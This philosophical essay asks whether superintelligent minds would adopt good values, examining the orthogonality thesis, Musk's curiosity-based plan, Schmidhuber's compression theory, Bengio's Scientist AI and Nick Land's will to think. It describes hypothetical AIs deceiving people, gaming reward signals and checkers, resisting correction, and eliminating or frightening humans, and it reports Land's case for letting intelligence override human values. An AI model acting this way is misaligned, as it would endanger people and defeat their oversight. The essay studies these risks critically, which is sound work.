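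A small change to the example shows that the inference is shaky. Suppose Ben learns that only half of all seasons are wet, and corrects his probabilities without changing his utilities. Rice still scores 2, but wheat now scores 3.375, so he switches to wheat. Anna has nothing to correct and stays with rice. Two minds that had always behaved alike now differ because one of them learned something, which should worry anyone who hopes to infer a machine's values from its behavior. But the example also shows that beliefs and values can be distinct even when choices don't reveal the difference, since Ben's correction changed only his probabilities. Even defenders of the thesis consider this argument weaker than the one from limited minds.

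Nobody has a good way to measure how oblique the relationship between intelligence and values is. One defender of the oblique view guesses that values lie about 3 degrees from the diagonal, which would mean that intelligence almost entirely determines them, but admits that it isn't clear what the number would measure.

Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. One reader argued that the thesis makes this work neither hopeless nor unnecessary. If superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those are values that we have or ought to have, then alignment matters as much as before. Yudkowsky anticipated part of the difficulty in 2004, when he proposed aiming a machine at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. That target allows for values that change with understanding.

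### Minds that evolved and minds that people trained

In his August 2026 paper, Heylighen argues that intelligence and values developed together in living things. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food or more poison. An animal spits out a bitter berry and so avoids being killed by its poison. Heylighen treats such reactions as substitutes for natural selection, since they reject a fatal action before it can kill. More complex animals developed further substitutes, such as the ability to see a thorn bush and imagine the pain of walking into it. Eyes and brains evolved to notice what mattered for survival, so an animal's picture of the world was never neutral. A bat's echolocation, for instance, picks out insects to catch and obstacles to avoid.

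This is a convincing account of why human knowledge and desires are so hard to separate, but it gives no reason to think that they became good together. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and blames it for pecking orders, coups and wars. The values that evolved alongside intelligence were mostly those that helped organisms survive and reproduce, and concern for others was only one of them.

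It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to AI systems, which people train. Heylighen traces organisms' drives to their need to keep rebuilding themselves to survive, and he thinks a language model has no such need. Its developers select it for usefulness, so he sees no reason for it to seek power, and worries more that it will flatter its users. He says it has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", and that its goals come from whoever is using it.

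But if a model's goals come from its users, the same intelligence can serve very different ends, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis claims. Heylighen acknowledges that terrorists and criminals may ask for help, that developers must train models to refuse, and that people can sometimes get around this training. His argument that a model absorbs facts and morals from the same text may explain why it is fairly easy to train a model to refuse, but it doesn't show that a model's knowledge and morals are inseparable.

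His evolutionary argument applies to trained minds only to the extent that their training resembles evolution. Both processes select for behaviour that passes some test, and abilities and preferences can develop together under either. The test for animals was survival, while the test for an AI system is whatever its developers reward. The preferences that develop alongside the system's intelligence will therefore be good only if the rewards encourage good ones.

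### Change and improvement

The most promising way intelligence could change values is by exposing distinctions a mind can't justify. People who think hard about ethics often notice that they have been treating similar cases differently, and a superintelligence would notice this far more often. A man who loves his dog but eats pork may come to believe there is no relevant difference between dogs and pigs. He could then give up pork or stop caring what happens to dogs. Either change would make his values more consistent, but only giving up pork would show more regard for others. Which he chooses will depend on how much he already cares about animals.

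## Would a mind that wanted only to understand treat others well?

If we can't count on a mind to abandon a bad goal, we could try to give it one that seems safe from the start. Elon Musk suggested curiosity when he founded the AI company xAI in 2023. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity far more interesting than a world without it. He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, 2023).

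Musk preferred giving a machine this goal to teaching it morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to teach. His idea is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since he relies on engineers, not intelligence, to give the machine the right goal. He needs to show that a machine with this goal would look after us.

Musk has repeated the argument since. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that the more we expand consciousness, the better we can understand the universe. The next year he said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he would like to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This is the attitude of a very curious person, and it shows that someone can find an outcome interesting even if it is good for no one.

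Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist to do so, and that understanding takes intelligence and probably consciousness, so the AI will want more of both, and more kinds of both. He said it will also be curious about where humanity is going. If it killed us, it would gain only enough matter to make slightly more identical robots, and it would never find out what we would have become. Musk called all this a matter of probability. He doesn't expect humans to stay in control of minds vastly more intelligent than they are, and said that understanding the universe was the best goal he could think of.

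Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion* describes a separate, economic argument of Musk's. He claims that an AI that thinks far enough ahead will want more human births and human settlements in space, and that one that doesn't "will not be able to afford its compute". That might be true while AI companies depend on paying customers, but a machine that could build its own power stations wouldn't need customers.

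Even if a superintelligence found people interesting, it might find something else more interesting or lose interest after a while. It might learn most by hurting us. It might also want our land, energy and atoms for its research.

### More interesting things than people

Musk usually compares humanity with rocks. Patel objected that a superintelligence could choose from much more than people and rocks, including whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that robots would all be the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that a machine that wanted variety could make its robots different. A mind that wants as much of something as possible has to compare us with the best use it can find for the same matter, so being preferable to rocks does little to protect us.

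Scott Alexander made a similar objection on his blog Astral Codex Ten within days of Musk's talk, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He suggested that after a thousand years of studying humans, a machine might find intelligent lizard-people more appealing. It might also be curious about the wrong parts of us. If the way our fingerprints form turned out to be the most complex thing about us, and our cooking could be explained by a few taste receptors, the machine might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed us sludge.

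There is a serious reason to doubt that a machine would share our sense of what is interesting. Most of us would rather hear why the neighbours are divorcing than how a crystal grows, because we live among people and need to know about them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, observe that what teaches a human something may not teach an AI anything, because the two learn differently and start from different knowledge. They allow that all general intelligences might eventually agree about what is interesting. A machine that learned from human writing might also pick up some of our curiosity about each other, much as Heylighen expects it to pick up our values. But its interest in us would then come from the way people trained it, not from a general wish to understand the universe.

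Musk also treats being interested in things and understanding them as the same goal, though they can conflict. A mind that enjoys being interested wants some puzzles to remain, while a mind that only wants answers has reason to get rid of whatever is hard to predict. Musk says an AI would want to know where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz replies that this is easiest to predict if humanity goes "nowhere".

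### Why interest ends

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, has defined it exactly. In his paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a curious machine records everything it observes and looks for patterns that let it store the record in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is one such pattern. It fits on one line, and anyone who knows it can describe the fall of many apples much more briefly. Each time the machine finds a pattern, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved.

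This explains why we can be bored in two opposite ways. A machine in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, so it has nothing left to learn. In front of a screen of random static, it can predict almost nothing, and it can't learn to do better because static has no pattern. Schmidhuber's first design, in 1990, rewarded the machine for being wrong, assuming it would learn from its mistakes, but such a machine can watch static forever. From 1991 he instead rewarded it for improving its predictions. He thinks people choose music in much the same way, avoiding both songs they have just heard ten times and songs too strange to follow.

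Now take a fixed record, and let $L_t$ be the length in bits of the shortest description the machine has found after $t$ steps. Its reward at each step is the reduction in length, and adding up the rewards gives a simple result:

$$r_t = L_{t-1} - L_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = L_0 - L_T \le L_0$$

Each reward is the number of bits by which the record shrinks, so the rewards can never add up to more than the record's original length. Suppose a machine has a million bits of observations about a village. It notices that people sleep at night and work by day, along with similar patterns, and compresses the record to 400,000 bits. Subtler patterns bring it down to 300,000 and then 290,000, after which the machine finds nothing more. Its rewards are 600,000, 100,000, 10,000 and then zero. The reward stops because the machine has learned what it could from the record, even though the villagers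 haven't changed.

Musk could reply that people aren't a fixed record, because they make new history every day. They do, but the machine is rewarded for new events only if they contain new kinds of pattern. Tomorrow's quarrel in the village will probably resemble earlier ones, apart from details nobody could have predicted, and the machine gets no reward for either the familiar or the random. How long people would stay interesting therefore depends on how often they do something that is both new in kind and possible to explain. Human culture may keep doing this for a very long time, though perhaps not for as long as a superintelligence could last.

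The machine might also stop studying us too early. It can't study everything to find out what is worth studying, so it has to guess where the next discovery will come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove, within their mathematical framework, that the probability of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. A machine that followed this rule would move on after a long time without a breakthrough, even if there were still something to discover about us.

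In a quotation on the site Quotewise, Musk adds a sense of beauty to the things he says would make an AI care about us. Schmidhuber thinks an observer finds a face beautiful if it can describe the face briefly, as a small departure from faces it already knows. That kind of beauty wouldn't help, because it would give an AI little reason to want eight billion different faces.

Schmidhuber once sounded a lot like Musk. *The Hindu* headlined a 2017 interview with him *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. But his theory implies that the interest will pass, and he has said so. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted that AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins until they understood them. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he expects most AIs to head for space, where there is far more energy and material, and to spread through the galaxy without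 us.

Schmidhuber finds it comforting that AIs would eventually stop caring about humans. According to Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*, he spent hours trying to calm Musk's fears by telling him so. Musk, by contrast, expects an AI's interest in us to protect us. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, Schmidhuber said that we don't kill all the ants just because we are smarter than they are. But builders can still kill ants without meaning to, because they rarely check for anthills before pouring a house's foundations.

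The theory also suggests how a machine could get its rewards without us. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009, and *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, an online supplement to a book he wrote with Nate Soares, repeats it. The machine could build devices that produce long, random-looking streams of data from a short number, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. If a 100-bit seed produced a million-bit stream, each revelation would save almost a million bits. That is more than the village would ever provide, and the machine could run millions of these devices at once.

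This sounds like cheating to most people. Schmidhuber could change the reward to ignore such tricks, but then someone would have to decide which patterns are worth discovering. That is a value judgment, and Musk chose curiosity partly to avoid asking whose values to use.

### Interest and cruelty

Alexander sums up his case by observing that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A superintelligence that found human happiness interesting might make half of us happy and keep the other half miserable for comparison. He adds that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but later returned to studies such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

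Researchers have also harmed human subjects. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the untreated disease progressed. Doctors misled the men about their diagnosis and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. Curiosity wasn't the only motive, and racism explains much of how the doctors could do this. But their interest in the men gave them a reason to keep the men ill, since treatment would have ended the study.

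Researchers now need consent, and ethics committees can stop a study that would do too much harm. These rules make some discoveries slower or impossible. People accept them because they care about something besides knowledge, and a mind that wanted only to understand would have no reason of its own to accept them. It might still treat people well when it wanted to observe their natural behaviour, since fear would change how they acted, but it could harm them if a different experiment required it.

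### What research uses up

Bostrom's machine that calculates pi is dangerous even though its subject is harmless and it does no experiments on anyone. The digits never end, and each further digit takes computing time, energy and storage, so the machine always has a reason to acquire more resources. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to the pursuit of knowledge as much as to other goals.

A more modest question might not help. Bostrom considers a machine that wants to make only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using more resources to check the count, and it has no reason to stop unless it wants something else. A machine that wanted to know whether a single theorem was true could keep checking the proof in the same way.

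The pi calculator is a poor model of a curious mind in one respect. Schmidhuber uses pi as an example of something that looks random but isn't, because a very short program generates all its digits. A machine he built would be delighted to find that program and would then lose interest in the digits. It would want to study something else, but it would still need computers and instruments. Alexander imagines it taking the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

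Musk's best reply is that we take up very little room. Schmidhuber points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth's biosphere. A machine with the whole solar system available could leave us our sunlight and our planet with almost no effect on its research. But if it had no other reason to spare us, even a billionth more energy would be a reason to take them. The comparison also applies only if the machine can already operate in space. Until then, it would have to use the same land and power stations that we do, and we could interfere with it far more easily.

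### Dividing 100 units of matter

An invented example brings these problems together. Suppose a mind wants only to understand, and has 100 units of matter to divide between living people, whom it studies, and computers, which it uses to study everything else. If it puts $x$ units into people, the understanding it gains each year is:

$$T(x) = a\sqrt{x} + 6\sqrt{100 - x}$$

The number $a$ represents how much people still have to teach. The square roots mean that each extra unit helps less than the one before, so that the mind needs four times as many people to learn twice as much from them. A little calculus gives the best division:

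$$x^{*} = \frac{100\,a^2}{a^2 + 36}$$

As the mind learns about people, $a$ falls.

| What people still have to teach ($a$) | Matter in living people | Matter in computers | Understanding gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| 4.5 | 36 | 64 | 75 |
| 1.75 | 7.84 | 92.16 | 62.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

The formula favors Musk's position because the first small amounts of matter that go into people are very productive, so the mind keeps somebody alive as long as $a$ is above zero. But between the first row and the third, it eliminates about seven in every eight people. If a community also needed at least 10 units to survive, the mind would do better with no people once $a$ fell below about 0.97.

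The formula doesn't include how well people live. Suppose contented people have 4.5 to teach, as in the second row, but frightened people have 8. The mind would frighten people, because doing so would raise its yearly gain from 75 to 100. It would also increase their share of the matter from 36 units to 64. Someone who judged the mind by how many humans it kept would think things were improving.

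### Truthfulness, and curiosity with care

The case for a truth-seeking mind rests on the dangers of dishonesty as well as on its finding us interesting. Musk told Patel that an AI trained to say things it doesn't believe could "go insane and do terrible things". His example was the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he said turns on its crew because it has conflicting orders about what they may know. He also argued that nobody can fool physics, because a rocket blows up if its engineer deceives himself about it.

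This is a good reason to expect a capable mind to have accurate beliefs about rockets. Patel replied that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had accurate beliefs about physics too. Musk answered that people stuck in such a system do their physics inside it, and mentioned Wernher von Braun, who had only wanted to go to the Moon. Von Braun's V-2 rockets killed thousands of people, and concentration camp prisoners died building them. The example supports Patel's point more than Musk's, because von Braun could care about getting the engineering right and still work on such a weapon.

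A mind could also seek the truth without telling it to others. Patel gave the example of an AI that designs an engine too complicated for people to check, then lies about what it has built. The AI would need to know the truth about the engine but wouldn't need to share it. A mind that wanted only to understand people would sometimes even have a reason to deceive them, because people tend to behave differently when they know what an experiment is about. Psychologists mislead their volunteers for this reason and explain afterwards.

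An AI that was reliably honest with us would be much safer, even if it didn't care about us. We could ask what it was planning and, if it told us soon enough, stop it. Honesty is worth trying to build into a machine, but engineers would have to build it in separately from curiosity.

Curiosity seems to do much more good in someone who also cares about what they study. Patel asked Musk why humans, who want to understand the universe, don't try to increase the number of chimpanzees, and Musk answered that we have set up protected areas for them. Jane Goodall is a better example for his side. She went to Tanzania in 1960 to study chimpanzees, came to know them as individuals, and later gave up most of her fieldwork to campaign for them. Through her research she saw what they needed and what was happening to them, and this mattered because she could be moved by what she learned. Scientists who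 infected chimpanzees with hepatitis in laboratories were curious about the same species, and they learned things that were useful to medicine.

The invented mind behaves differently if it cares even moderately about people's welfare. Suppose it gains 0.5 points for every unit of matter in people who are living well. When people have nothing left to teach it, it still keeps 64 units of them, where before it kept none. It also stops frightening them, because contented people are now worth at least 104 points a year to it and frightened people are worth 100. But a weaker concern, worth 0.3 points or less, would save nobody once $a$ reached zero. And if frightened people had 9 to teach rather than 8, the mind would frighten them, because it would gain about 108 points by doing so and at most about 107 by leaving them content. A large enough discovery can outweigh this kind of care, which is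 one reason human researchers treat consent as a requirement rather than another quantity to weigh.

Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal and doesn't mind giving an AI some curiosity, but he objects to making curiosity the whole plan. He would eventually like AIs to start from good principles in human literature and reason about morality better than we do, as people once did when they noticed that slavery contradicted their other beliefs.

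### Could anyone build a purely curious mind?

Alexander also objects that engineers don't know how to give an AI this goal, or any other, with much confidence. They reward the behaviour they want and discourage the rest, but several goals can produce that behaviour. An AI that discovers Mayan cities in the jungle and sends probes to Neptune's moons may want to learn about the universe roughly as we do. It may also want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, a goal that an empty solar system would serve very well. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and see future children as needless complications. If all these versions passed the same tests while they were weak, the tests wouldn't show which one the engineers had built.

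Alexander acknowledges that every AI company has this problem. Musk's other reason for avoiding explicit moral training was the "Waluigi effect", named after the evil counterpart of the video game character Luigi. According to this theory, teaching a machine to be good also teaches it how to be bad, so a small change could turn it into the opposite of what its makers wanted. Alexander thinks there is little evidence for this, since hard training against praising Nazis seems to have made ChatGPT refuse to praise them. He adds that if the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip, coming to prefer dull things and replacing our cities with moon dust.

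Grok, xAI's chatbot, is not a mind driven by curiosity, so its behaviour does not test Musk's idea, although people sometimes treat it as evidence. In November 2026, for example, Grok criticised Musk for being friendly on X with a man whom *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes as a Nazi. An admirer could call this fearless truth-seeking, and a critic could find worse examples. Patel said much of the training of such systems rewards them for solving problems whose answers a program can check, which encourages correct answers or ways to fool the checker. Musk also said he would tell Grok not to forget to "expand human consciousness", so if Grok did care about people after that, the instruction might well be the reason.

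It also isn't always clear whose model is behind a product's behaviour. In October 2026, Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by the rival company Anthropic, along with other companies' image and music generators (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). Musk's prediction is also about a mind powerful enough to do without us, and a chatbot that depends on its company for electricity hasn't faced the choice of whether to do so.

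### Understanding without wanting anything

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without being curious about it. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would work with probabilities and consider several theories when the evidence didn't settle which was right. The system would neither have nor pursue goals in the world.

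Musk's machine would want to find things out, so it could want to use the atoms in our bodies to build instruments. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely a theory was to be true, but would have no preference about whether anyone tested it. It could suggest an experiment, but people would decide whether to carry it out. No one yet knows whether engineers can build a system this capable without it acquiring goals along the way.

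If they can, whoever asks the questions will set the direction, whether toward a cure or a poison. Someone could also connect the system to a machine that does have goals, as Armstrong imagined doing with an Oracle. Bengio and colleagues suggest a protective version, in which the Scientist AI estimates the probability that another AI's planned action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

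Alexander makes a related argument for building AIs that follow instructions. If Musk had an obedient AI, he could order it to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made curiosity its final goal, he couldn't take that back. Musk wants to avoid making himself a dictator, but choosing the machine's only goal would be a bigger decision than any single order. An obedient machine lets people change their minds, but it would also obey people who want to use it to hurt others.

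## Should intelligence be increased for its own sake and left to choose its ends?

Musk and his critics disagree about which goal a superintelligence should have, but they mostly assume that people will choose it. The British philosopher Nick Land would leave the choice to intelligence itself. He thinks a mind should put becoming more intelligent above every fixed value, and he calls this the will to think. His argument builds on the idea that greater intelligence is useful for most goals, which hardly anyone disputes.

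### Intelligence as a means

Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to want more intelligence and more information, because both lead to better decisions. The dam program described earlier shows how to put a number on this. Once debris has blocked the river, a slow release floods 60 homes in any weather, while waiting floods none in light rain and 100 in heavy rain. With a 30% chance of heavy rain, the protective version waits and expects 30 flooded homes. A perfect forecast would let it wait if light rain was coming and release water if heavy rain was coming, which brings the expected number down to:

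$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 60 = 18$$

The forecast saves 12 homes on average. It doesn't help the destructive version, which floods the most homes by filling the reservoir whatever the weather. In simple models like this one, free information never does harm, but it has value only if it could change a decision.

Outside such models, more knowledge can make an agent worse off. For example, robbers have less reason to threaten a bank clerk who clearly doesn't know the combination to the safe. More thinking can also be not worthwhile if the agent can get good advice or if thinking uses too many resources. The sea squirt, for instance, digests part of its brain after it settles in one place.

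Bostrom thinks an agent would value intelligence very highly in one special case, when its goal could absorb almost unlimited resources and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and shaping the future as it likes. Even then, the agent would want intelligence only as a means to its goal.

### The will to think

Land became known in the 1990s as a member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of philosophers and writers at the University of Warwick. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* reports that he loathes the language of human rights, and describes the right-wing attack on liberal humanism that he calls the Dark Enlightenment. His politics and his view of intelligence both rest on his admiration for ruthless selection. He writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that evolution produced it by killing nearly everything else.

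Land's argument about intelligence has four steps. The first is that every final goal nature has produced began as a means to something else and outgrew that role. It arose "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", a phrase the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). For example, parents who loved their children kept more of them alive, so love spread, and it has since outgrown that function so far that people adopt strangers' babies. Land infers that the only real purposes are the means that serve almost any goal, such as survival, efficiency, resources and creativity.

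The second step is that a mind improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves some other goal, because each improvement helps it make the next. The third is that self-improvement is therefore the only goal that can last. Land calls the resulting superintelligence Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. He says that whatever we want leads through Pythia, and concludes that "what we really want, is Pythia". This is a version of the diagonality thesis in which goals converge on intelligence itself.

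Finally, Land argues that anyone who doubts all this has to think in order to doubt it. "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding", he writes. Those who refuse to think can't defend their refusal, and he expects them to lose to those who do think.

The first step is about where goals came from, which doesn't settle what they are now. A woman who adopts a baby, for example, doesn't love it as a means to anything. If means can become final goals, evolution has already turned a few final goals into many, including friendship, music and revenge, which looks more like variety than convergence. Pollack accepts that Land may be right about evolution but draws a different lesson. He argues that if nature is all there is, nobody has set us a purpose, so he is free to care about human happiness or to love his neighbour. Land dismisses such concerns as "monkey business",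 but Pollack says he sides with humanity either way.

The third step fails because needing something to reach a goal doesn't make it the goal. A woman may have to save money before she can visit her sister, but that doesn't mean she really wants money.

The last step resembles Ferrero's point that nobody can question agency without acting as an agent, and it proves just as little about what to value. A man might think hard about whether to spend his evenings on philosophy or with his children, and choose his children. He relied on thought to decide, but he doesn't contradict himself by then giving up philosophy in the evenings.

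### What will win and what ought to win

The argument's strongest step is about competition. Suppose two machines start out equal. The first puts everything into improving itself and becomes 10% more powerful each year. The second puts enough of its resources into making paperclips to slow its growth to 9%. The first machine is about 2.5 times as powerful as the second after 100 years and about 96 times as powerful after 500.

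But a third machine might want paperclips and be patient. If it makes none for 500 years and devotes all its resources to improving itself, it will be as powerful as the first. So competition would eliminate impatient machines, but not the desire for paperclips. Land's defenders doubt that a machine could keep such a goal while rebuilding its own mind for centuries. They could also say that if the rivalry never ends, the patient machine would never get to make paperclips, and would behave as if intelligence were its final goal.

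Even if Land is right that minds devoted to increasing their own intelligence will eventually take over, it doesn't follow that they should. Similarly, a doctor can predict that cancer cells will multiply unchecked and outcompete the healthy cells around them without thinking that this is good.

The philosopher Reza Negarestani presses this objection in a polemic published by Triple Ampersand, *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He accuses Land of treating whatever survives as deserving to survive, and of dismissing every objection as a symptom of fear to avoid answering it. One of his examples is Wolf Larsen, the brutal sea captain in Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*, who has taught himself philosophy and lectures his victims on the survival of the strong. His brother, Death Larsen, can barely read or write and is at least as good at cruelty. Wolf goes blind and loses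 everything, which Negarestani describes as "the world ruining you without endorsing you". Death wins without having any theory, so winning does not show that Wolf's theory is right.

Negarestani also argues that what survives selection depends on the surroundings, which people can partly build. He takes this point from Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who tried to found a general science of organisation. If the law requires trials, for example, a drug company does well by showing that its medicine works, but without that requirement it may do better through good advertising.

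Land expects money and technology to move from places with rules like these to places where the rules are weaker. They often do, and an agreement to restrain the development of AI could fail in the same way if a few countries stayed out of it. That is a reason to make such agreements broad rather than to hope they fail. Bodies have the same difficulty with cells that break the rules, and most bodies suppress cancer for decades.

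### Gandhi's two pills

In a standard illustration of goal preservation, Mahatma Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that he would kill if he took it. He would still refuse if he were more intelligent.

Land calls the example of Gandhi and the pill "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought". In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change what he wants, perhaps radically. Nobody can predict how his wants would change, because only someone who has taken the pill could follow the reasoning. Land insists that Gandhi must either take it or refuse, and asks whether, when we want to act rightly, there is "anything we trust above intelligence". He thinks any answer other than "no" contradicts itself.

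Land has a point. Few adults wish they had fixed their values for good at age ten, though they couldn't have foreseen then how those values would change. One of Land's defenders adds that we are lucky our early ancestors didn't hold back. But people generally approve of the values they end up with, however they got them. If Gandhi took the first pill, he would be glad he had, because he would then want to kill people. So we can learn little from people's approval of their new values unless we also know how the change came about.

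Before taking Land's pill, a reasonable person would want to know whether it changes values through better reasoning or as a side effect. Gandhi can approve in advance of changing his values because he learns that some creature he had ignored can suffer, even if he can't guess which creature. But if the pill dulled his response to other people's pain, his greater intelligence would be no reason to trust his new values. He would also want to know what happened to other people who took it, whether there was an antidote, and whether he could try a tenth of a dose and then talk to friends who hadn't taken any. And he should ask how powerful he would be by the time anyone noticed something had gone wrong.

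Some invented figures show why the answers matter. Suppose Gandhi expects to save 1,000 lives as he is. With the pill he would save 10,000 if he still cared about people, but cost 50,000 if he stopped caring. If $p$ is the chance that he stops, the pill is worth taking only when:

$$10{,}000\,(1 - p) - 50{,}000\,p > 1{,}000, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 0.15$$

Land says that nobody can foresee the changes. If so, Gandhi has no good grounds for thinking that $p$ is below 15%, and he should wait until he knows more. Land could object that this calculation uses Gandhi's present values, which taking the pill might show to be mistaken. That is possible, but the first pill would also leave Gandhi sure that his old values were mistaken.

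There are also more than two options. One of Land's readers suggested that Gandhi could look for a way to become more intelligent with less risk to his values, or first try to work out what it would mean for values to improve. A defender replied that so much thinking would change his values anyway. It may well, although some people think hard about ethics and decide to keep the values they had. Even if his values did change, ordinary thinking is slow enough for Gandhi to notice the change and argue about it with other people.

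Whether we trust anything more than intelligence depends on what we are trusting intelligence to do. A patient may trust her surgeon's judgement about removing a tumour far more than her own without agreeing to let him decide whether her organs would be more useful to other people.

### The argument from selection pressure

In April 2026, a writer using the name lumpenspace restated Land's case more plainly. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a paperclip maximiser could exist. But it argues that we shouldn't expect a mind that keeps examining and improving itself to retain a crude goal it happened to pick up in training. It also argues that when minds have to compete, those whose goals depend directly on intelligence and on keeping their options open will tend to win.

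One reason is that keeping a crude goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser must keep redefining "paperclip" in terms of its latest physics, reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. The essay doesn't estimate the size of this handicap. A machine able to run a solar system might need only a tiny share of its resources to keep track of what counts as a paperclip, though even a small handicap can matter if the competition lasts long enough.

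The essay's other main evidence comes from human history. Evolution gave us an urge to see what was in the next valley, and we ended up mapping radiation left over from the Big Bang. Lumpenspace argues that if intelligence changed our inherited drives that much, we shouldn't expect a machine's goals to stay the same when it is far more intelligent than we are. Yudkowsky uses much the same history as a warning that a mind's goals can easily diverge from what shaped it. Both may be right, because goals that drift as a mind grows could move towards curiosity or, just as well, away from concern for whoever built the mind.

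A single machine might also defeat all its rivals before competition could erode its goal. Lumpenspace calls this possibility "the real crux" and answers that such a machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for the unexpected. In the discussion that followed, lumpenspace compared the machine to the British Empire, which dominated its world and was highly inventive, then stagnated and broke up. But the empire, unlike the machine, had rivals throughout. And the machine's need for intelligence shows only that it would value intelligence as a means, which the paperclip maximiser already does.

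Some readers doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. One pointed to ants, which do very well by being closely adapted to their surroundings. Software that copied itself using almost no resources and adopted its competitors' best techniques might do even better, and huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs could overwhelm a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

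Another reader argued that since thinking uses energy, selection works against intelligence unless its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. Greater intelligence has often met that test by opening up new sources of energy. If those run out, the winners could be locust-like space probes, just clever enough to copy themselves and consume whatever they reach. Land's sympathisers answered that humans are the most intelligent species on Earth and command the most energy, and that a fleet of stupid probes would lose to one with a better strategy. This may be true while there are still strategies to discover. The prediction therefore depends on whether the benefits of intelligence will always outweigh the energy it uses, and we can't learn that from a few million years of evolution on one planet.

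Defenders of the orthogonality thesis complained that the essay attacks something they don't believe, since even the strong thesis is about which minds someone could build, not which ones training or competition is likely to produce. But many people take it to mean more. Lumpenspace cited a poll from another online forum in which 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis meant that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated.

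The essay also lists results that would count against its argument, including highly capable systems that keep their original training targets even as their understanding of the world changes, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Researchers could look for both in simulations, although a result from a small simulated world might not hold for a superintelligence.

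### Intelligence as a final goal

Land doesn't promise that this will be good for people. When critics object that a machine devoted to its own intelligence would be the end of us, he answers that this doesn't make his view false. That is correct as a reply about what will happen, but he also wants us to welcome it, and the objection is relevant to whether we should. He describes "the organization of society to meet human needs" as "a degraded perversion", so someone who cares about human needs has no reason to take his advice.

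Lumpenspace is less scornful but no more reassuring, and in a reply to one reader denied having argued that peaceful coexistence was likely. The essay argues instead that the end of human dominance needn't be the end of everything valuable, because other minds might have richer understanding and create new kinds of beauty. If those minds enjoyed their lives and cared about one another, their existence would be a good thing. But the argument from selection gives no reason to expect this, because selection favours whatever helps a mind to win, which might be kindness when the mind needs allies or cruelty when it doesn't.

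Making greater intelligence the goal leaves most of what matters undecided. One critic pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endless branches of mathematics. A mind could become more intelligent by working with other minds or by taking them apart to see how they think.

Few people seem to want more intelligence whatever the consequences when they consider particular cases. In the same discussion, one of Land's defenders said that humans matter more than other animals largely because they think better, and that dogs might matter as much as people if they were as clever. But when asked to imagine a being that would become less valuable as it grew more intelligent, the same person gave the example of an AI that tortured people, which they would not want to become any smarter.

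## What do stories about people made superintelligent say?

An ideal that sounds attractive in general can look quite different once someone imagines a particular mind living by it. Fiction writers have imagined such minds for decades by making ordinary people vastly more intelligent. In "Understand" (1991), by the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang, two men take the same drug and end up with opposite aims.

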